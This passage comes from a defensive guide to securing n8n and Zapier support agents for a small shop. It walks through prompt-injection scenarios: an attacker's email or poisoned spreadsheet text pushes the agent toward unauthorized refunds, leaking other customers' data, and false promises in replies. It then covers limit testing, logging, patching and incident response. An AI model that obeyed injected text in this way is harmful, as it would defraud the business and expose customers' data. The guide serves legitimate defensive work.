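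The attack can succeed even if the support agent ignores the injection, because the workflow copies the email either way. A more robust model in the support agent would therefore not protect the reporting agent. The attack would also be hard to trace, because the log would show a scheduled run that no outsider had started.

The builder of the reporting agent should treat the spreadsheet as untrusted content, even though only the shop's own software writes to it. A weekly report often doesn't need the customers' words, so the support workflow could save only the date, the amount and a category from a fixed list. If the manager wants to know what customers are saying, an agent with no access to the database or outgoing email can summarise their messages, and the summary should go straight to the manager, not to another agent.

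Labeling text with its origin could help here, but the label has to stay attached when a workflow copies the text. A spreadsheet cell holds only the text, so the builder has to add a column for the origin and have every later workflow check it. After an attack, someone also has to delete the stored text and any summaries or memories that agents have made from it.

The support agent doesn't need a memory shared between customers. If the builder wants it to remember earlier conversations, each customer's memory should be separate, so that one customer's email never enters the context when the agent answers another customer.

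### One email against both versions of the agent

Suppose an attacker emails the shop from his own address, which passes the sender checks. He has bought a teapot for 48 euros and a dinner service for 300 euros, and both arrived undamaged. He wants another customer's address and order history, refunds for both purchases, and access to the shop's internal systems. Assume the injection in his email works and the model attempts all of this.

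The original agent has six tools and no limits. The limited agent has the narrowed tools and credentials, refund rules and isolated code described so far.

| What the attacker wants | Original agent | Limited agent | Limit responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's data | Succeeds | Refused | The workflow sets the customer in both look-ups |
| Send data to an address he chooses | Succeeds | Refused | The workflow sets the recipient, and the web tools are gone |
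| Contact an internal server | May succeed | Refused | The web tools are gone, with egress control as a backup |
| Refund another customer's order | Succeeds | Refused | The policy check compares the order's owner with the sender |
| Refund the dinner service in full | Succeeds | Waits for a person | The cap on unattended refunds |
| Refund the teapot | Succeeds | Succeeds | None |
| Get a false statement in the reply | Succeeds | Succeeds | None |
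| Get a false note into a record | Succeeds if the shop files replies | Succeeds if the shop files replies | None |

The sandbox does little in this run, though it would matter if the attacker had attached a malicious image.

The teapot refund goes through because the order belongs to the sender, has arrived and costs less than 50 euros. The cap applies to each order, so the model can also refund 50 euros of the dinner service without approval. The attacker gets up to 98 euros (48 + 50), compared with 348 euros on his own orders under the original design. The other 250 euros need approval. A reviewer who sees that request alongside the two earlier refunds has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong, but by then the 98 euros may be gone.

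The reply can contain anything the model writes, such as a claim that the shop has promised the attacker a free replacement. He could later show it to staff and insist that they honour it. If the sender is instead an honest customer who forwarded a message containing someone else's injection, the reply could direct her to a fake payment page. The workflow can block replies with links to other websites, but it can't reliably detect a false promise or a fraudster's phone number.

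If the shop files each reply with the customer's ticket, the false promise also becomes a note in the shop's records. The agent's read-only database login doesn't prevent this, because the workflow saves the reply with a different credential. An employee may later mistake the note for a colleague's decision. The workflow should mark the note as the agent's text and keep the original email beside it. The refund check should never use such notes as evidence.

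## Testing the limits and keeping them in force

The limited agent withstands that email only if its limits work as the builder intended, and she can't confirm that from the settings screen. The flaw GitLab recorded let several AI nodes ignore a credential's domain list, even though the list looked correct. A builder could have found the flaw by putting a dummy key in the credential, pointing one of those nodes at a server of her own that wasn't on the list, and seeing the key arrive.

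### Testing fixed limits without the model

To test a fixed limit, the builder calls the tool directly with a forbidden input. Ordinary code normally gives the same answer to the same input, so one clear refusal shows that the rule covers that case. Sending the agent an email written to provoke the forbidden call is a poor test, because if nothing happens, the builder can't tell whether the rule blocked the call or the model never made it.

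For the support agent, she can run these tests on a copy of the workflow with invented customers and the payment provider's test mode:

| Limit | Forbidden test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Order owner | Refund another customer's order | The policy check refuses |
| Refund total | Refund 4,801 cents on an order that cost 4,800 | The policy check refuses |
| Daily cap | Make a fourth unattended refund within 24 hours | The unattended refund tool refuses |
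| Recipient | Supply another address along with the reply text | The reply still goes only to the verified sender |
| Database login | Log in directly and try to change an order | The database refuses |
| Mail token | Use it to read the inbox | Gmail refuses |
| Runner's network access | Contact an outside address from a Code node | The connection fails |

Each test of a forbidden call needs a matching permitted call that succeeds. Otherwise, an expired token or a database outage could look like a working rule. The database and mail tests also have to use the login directly, outside the workflow, because the workflow's narrow tools would hide a login that permits too much.

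The builder should also test the daily cap by sending two refund requests at the same time when only one refund is left. The result depends on timing, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the cap works, and the builder should repeat the test many times.

### Testing the model with repeated attempts

Testing the model's behaviour shows only how often injections succeed. The builder puts them into emails and any other text the agent reads, then counts how often the model requests a forbidden call. The count should include requests that the policy check blocks, and it should come from the record of tool calls, not the model's reply.

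If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that 60 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^60, which is about 4.6% when *p* is 5%. A model with a success rate above 5% would fail all 60 attempts less than one time in twenty, so 5% is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate when no attempt succeeds. For *n* attempts without a success, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so 300 attempts lower it to about 1%. A single success in 60 attempts raises the bound to about 7.7%.

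The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Sixty rewordings of the same trick tell the builder little more than a few attempts would.

Neither bound covers an attacker who reads the agent's replies and adapts his next email, because both bounds describe only attacks like those in the test and he is searching for one it missed. Even without adapting, an attacker who sends 100 independent emails, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The builder can use the measured success rate to choose between models or to notice that an update made attacks succeed more often, but a low rate can't justify removing the refund cap.

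An agent that ignored every email would score perfectly on this test, so the builder also has to measure how many legitimate tasks it completes. Her set of ordinary emails should include awkward ones, such as a question about a gift or one in which a customer quotes a scam message and asks whether it is genuine. If the agent handled 54 of 60 correctly before a change and 45 afterwards, its completion rate fell from 90% to 75%. She should read the failures before deciding whether the added protection is worth it, since clearer instructions may be enough to fix some of them.

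### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who didn't build the agent needs evidence from the running system, because a diagram or the builder's description may be months out of date.

| Item | Evidence that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Tool list | An export of the live workflow and every workflow it calls, matched against the inventory |
| Credential scopes | The permissions shown by the outside service, plus a refused call outside them |
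| Runner mode | The setting `N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external` on the running instance, and a separate runner container of the same version |
| Egress rules | Failed connections to an unlisted address from both the n8n container and the runner |
| Approval settings | A test refund that waited in the staff channel, and another that expired without being paid |
| Owner | A named person who still works there, knows the agent's purpose and can shut it down |

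Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and an explicit purpose. It warns that if several agents share a secret, nobody can tell which one acted, and revoking the secret becomes slow and incomplete. So the shop's support agent shouldn't share its payment key with the workflow that charges for new orders.

### What to log

A log of the agent's replies alone is nearly useless for an investigation. Microsoft says each record should show the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, any user it acted for, and the time. An identifier should link the platform's, the tool's and the outside service's records of the same action.

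For a refund, the shop could log the run number, the workflow version, the verified sender, order 1047, the amount of 4,800 cents, the policy check's decision, the name of any approver, and the payment provider's transaction number. Refused calls belong in the log too, because several in a row may be the first sign of an attack.

The log also needs to be out of the attacker's reach. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, advises collecting logs outside n8n because an attacker may delete a malicious workflow after running it. According to n8n's *Stream logs to external systems*, Enterprise customers can send events to another system as they happen, including tool calls, workflow changes, credential sharing and community node installations. A shop on a cheaper plan can have the refund workflow write each decision to an outside database, using a login that can add rows but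 not change or delete them.

According to n8n's *Manage execution data*, n8n by default deletes finished runs after 14 days, or sooner if the total exceeds 10,000. An instance with 2,000 runs a day therefore keeps about five days of history. If an injection sat in a spreadsheet for three weeks before an agent read it, n8n would already have deleted the record of how it got there.

Zapier keeps separate records for ordinary workflows, agents and its MCP server. It keeps workflow history for 29 to 69 days and advises customers who need longer records to export it regularly. For each agent run, Zapier shows what information the agent used and how it carried out its instructions. Calls through the MCP server appear in a separate History tab.

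Zapier's audit log differs from all of these. It records changes to the account, such as a shared app connection or a tool added to an MCP server. Team plans include six months of the log, and Enterprise plans include twelve. Enterprise customers can also stream these events to their own security tools. *New* (Stych, 2026), Zapier's announcement of this feature, warns that existing streams don't pick up the new events automatically and that Zapier doesn't send past events.

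LangChain developers can turn on LangSmith, the company's tracing service, to record a run as a tree of steps, with the inputs and outputs of each model call and tool call. This makes it easy to see which text preceded a strange request. A trace doesn't prove what the outside service did, so the shop still needs the payment provider's own records.

### Private data in the logs

A complete log of the support agent's work contains customers' emails, addresses and orders. Someone who can't open the customer database may still be able to read much of that data in the run history. LangSmith traces can expose the same kind of data, so developers should mask private fields before the data leaves their program.

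n8n's Enterprise plan can hide this data from people who view a run. But n8n's *Redact execution data* notes that the stored data doesn't change, so anyone with direct access to n8n's database can still read it. Redaction also removes run data from streamed logs. A shop that turns it on needs a separate, restricted record of refund decisions, or investigators may see that a tool ran without learning what it did.

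Logs can also contain secrets. *CVE-2026-65589* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that wrote some API keys in plain text into n8n's run records. In versions before 1.123.64, it affected keys that builders had set up as custom headers for a model. Upgrading doesn't remove the keys from old records or exports, so affected organizations should also replace them.

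### n8n's built-in audit

n8n can check an instance for common problems. n8n's *Run security audits* lists five reports:

| Report | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Credentials | Credentials that no workflow uses, or no active one |
| Database | Expressions in SQL queries, and unused query parameters |
| File system | Nodes that work with files |
| Nodes | Risky built-in nodes, community nodes and custom nodes |
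| Instance | Unprotected webhooks (web addresses that start workflows), missing security settings and an outdated version |

These reports can help a reviewer find a forgotten payment key or a query vulnerable to SQL injection. They don't cover whether a credential's scope is too broad, whether the model chooses an email's recipient, or whether the refund cap works.

GitGuardian suggests running the audit on a schedule through n8n's public API and sending the results to a monitored system. It also suggests disabling that API if the shop doesn't otherwise need it. The shop can still run scheduled audits with the API disabled by scheduling the `n8n audit` command on the server.

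### How the limits decay

Permissions usually grow through small, reasonable changes. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they add write access that is also broader than the job needs, and nobody revisits the decision.

The same could happen to the support agent in December, when a carrier loses a truckload of teapots. A colleague attaches the HTTP Request node so the agent can check the carrier's website. If nobody removes the node after the parcels turn up, the agent can once again send data anywhere.

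| Change | What it can undo | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| A tool added for one request | The separation of private data from ways out | The workflow's change history, or Zapier's event for a new MCP tool |
| A credential shared for convenience | The limit on who can issue refunds | Sharing events in n8n's streamed logs and Zapier's audit log |
| An imported template | Fixed recipients and narrow tools | The inputs and tools of the imported workflow |
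| A departed owner's connection | The link between an account and a responsible person | A comparison of connection owners with the staff list |
| A changed MCP server | The review of its tools | A comparison with the saved tool descriptions |

Templates deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because their authors want them to work for as many people as possible and so may let the model fill in every field. The person importing a template also has to choose a credential, and the one already at hand may be an administrator's.

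If the company forgets to close a departed employee's outside account, the agent keeps acting with that person's access. Transferring the connection to a new owner on Zapier doesn't change which outside account it uses, so the new owner should reconnect it with an account meant for the agent.

Every temporary permission needs an end date that software enforces, because a reminder to remove the HTTP tool in January is easy to miss.

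### A rhythm for reviews

The shop can tie most checks to events, so that a risky change doesn't wait for the next calendar review:

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Any change to tools, accounts, rules or templates | The inventory and the fixed-limit tests, with a second person's approval |
| A new model or system prompt | The injection attempts and the ordinary emails |
| Someone leaves or changes jobs | That person's connections, on the same day |
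| Every week | Refused calls, the n8n audit and new security advisories |
| Every month | n8n updates |
| Every quarter | Scopes, sharing and unused access, plus a practice shutdown |

The quarterly access review follows AWS's advice, and the other intervals are a reasonable starting point for a small shop. More elaborate monitoring takes longer to become useful. The AWS and SANS guidance reported by Help Net Security recommends at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning rules that detect unusual behaviour. The refund cap works from the first email, so it should be in place before that period begins.

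The same guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. The shop could disable the refund tool after five refused refund calls in an hour. An attacker could trigger this deliberately, but staff could still issue refunds by hand.

### Patching a self-hosted n8n instance

n8n recommends updating at least once a month. That is too slow for serious security flaws. n8n publishes its source code, so anyone can study a fix once it is public and work out how to attack older versions, sometimes within hours.

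For flaws rated High or Critical, n8n notifies cloud customers and registered self-hosted users at least 48 hours before it publishes the advisory. It doesn't release the patch until the day of the advisory, so the shop should use the notice period to make sure somebody is free to install it. GitGuardian counted 48 numbered flaws in n8n between January 2026 and the time of its research, so this won't be rare.

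A practical routine looks like this:

1. Register a monitored address for n8n's security notices.
2. Read the release notes for every version between the current one and the new one.
3. Back up the database and the encryption key, and store them separately, because together they reveal every credential.
4. Install the update on a test copy and run the fixed-limit tests.
5. Update n8n and its external runner to the same exact version.
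6. Repeat the tests that are safe to run on the live system, and run the audit.

For an urgent patch, the shop may have to limit the test in step 4 to the few checks that protect money and customer data. Skipping the backup would be a mistake, because returning to the old version doesn't undo the update's database changes. n8n's encryption key rotation, which version 3.0 turns on by default, also stores credentials in a format that older versions can't read. To roll back, the shop may have to restore the backup and lose whatever changed after it.

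### Responding to suspected manipulation

Suppose a customer reports that the agent sent her a strange payment link, and the log shows several refused refunds from the same hour. Staff should first stop the triggers. They should also cancel runs in progress and refunds waiting for approval, and pause any other workflow that reads the support agent's records.

The next step is to revoke the credentials at the outside services. Switching off the workflow doesn't do this, because Gmail, the database and the payment provider accept a valid token whether or not the workflow is running. Someone who has copied the payment key can keep issuing refunds while the n8n editor shows the agent as inactive. Deleting the credential from n8n doesn't revoke it either, since that removes only n8n's copy.

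Forgotten tokens can remain valid for a long time. GitGuardian searched public code for n8n's own API tokens, and 321 of the 896 n8n instances it could reach still accepted at least one leaked token.

If the attacker only wrote an email, he probably never saw a credential. But staff can't know that in the first few minutes, and after a false alarm the shop only has to do some reconnecting. Microsoft advises practising the shutdown and checking that it invalidates the tokens. A simple way to check is to make a harmless call with the old token and confirm that the service refuses it.

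Preserving the logs comes third because n8n usually keeps its history for days, while a thief can issue many refunds in a minute. With enough people, the shop can preserve the logs while it stops the thief. n8n doesn't automatically delete runs that have a tag or rating, so tagging the suspicious ones preserves them. Staff should also export those runs and the records from the mail service, database and payment provider.

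Some obvious clean-up actions destroy or hide evidence. Deleting a Zapier agent deletes its activity, and deleting an MCP action deletes its logs. On n8n's Enterprise plan, deleting a credential can stop even administrators from viewing run data for workflows that used it. The shop should therefore revoke the credential at the service but leave its entry in n8n until someone has exported the runs.

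Then the shop issues new secrets. If the attacker came in through a flaw in n8n, the shop has to install the patch before entering the new secrets, or the attacker could steal those too. It should replace every secret the affected server stored, including the model provider's key and the credentials of unrelated workflows.

Fidelis Security advises rotating `N8N_ENCRYPTION_KEY` after one of the expression flaws, but n8n has no command to change that key on an existing database. n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes it as the instance key, which protects the data encryption keys used to encrypt stored credentials. The instance owner can rotate the data encryption key with a button, but old records keep the previous key until someone updates them.

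If an attacker may have read the instance key, pressing the button is not enough. n8n's procedure is to set up a new instance with an empty database and a new key, then move the workflows and credentials across. The export writes the credentials to disk in plain text, so staff have to protect the file and delete it afterwards. A team with few credentials could skip the export and enter newly issued ones by hand. Either way, each service has to revoke the old secrets, because anyone with the old key and a copy of the old database can still decrypt them.

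The run history doesn't move to the new instance, which is another reason to export it first. n8n also recommends deleting old backups, but the shop should keep one encrypted copy offline until the investigation ends. Imported workflows stay unpublished, so staff can check each one for steps the attacker added.

Such a move makes sense when someone may have accessed the server, its files or a backup containing the key, but not when an email manipulated only the model.

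The last task before restarting is to find any injected text the incident left behind. Staff can start by searching tickets, order notes, spreadsheets and any agent memory for the suspicious email's sender, links and unusual phrases. A phrase search will miss text that a model has summarised or reworded, so they should also list every record the affected runs wrote, find out which workflows read those records, and check what those workflows wrote in turn. After removing the text, they can replay the original email several times on a test copy to check whether the model still requests the forbidden calls and whether the repaired limits refuse them.
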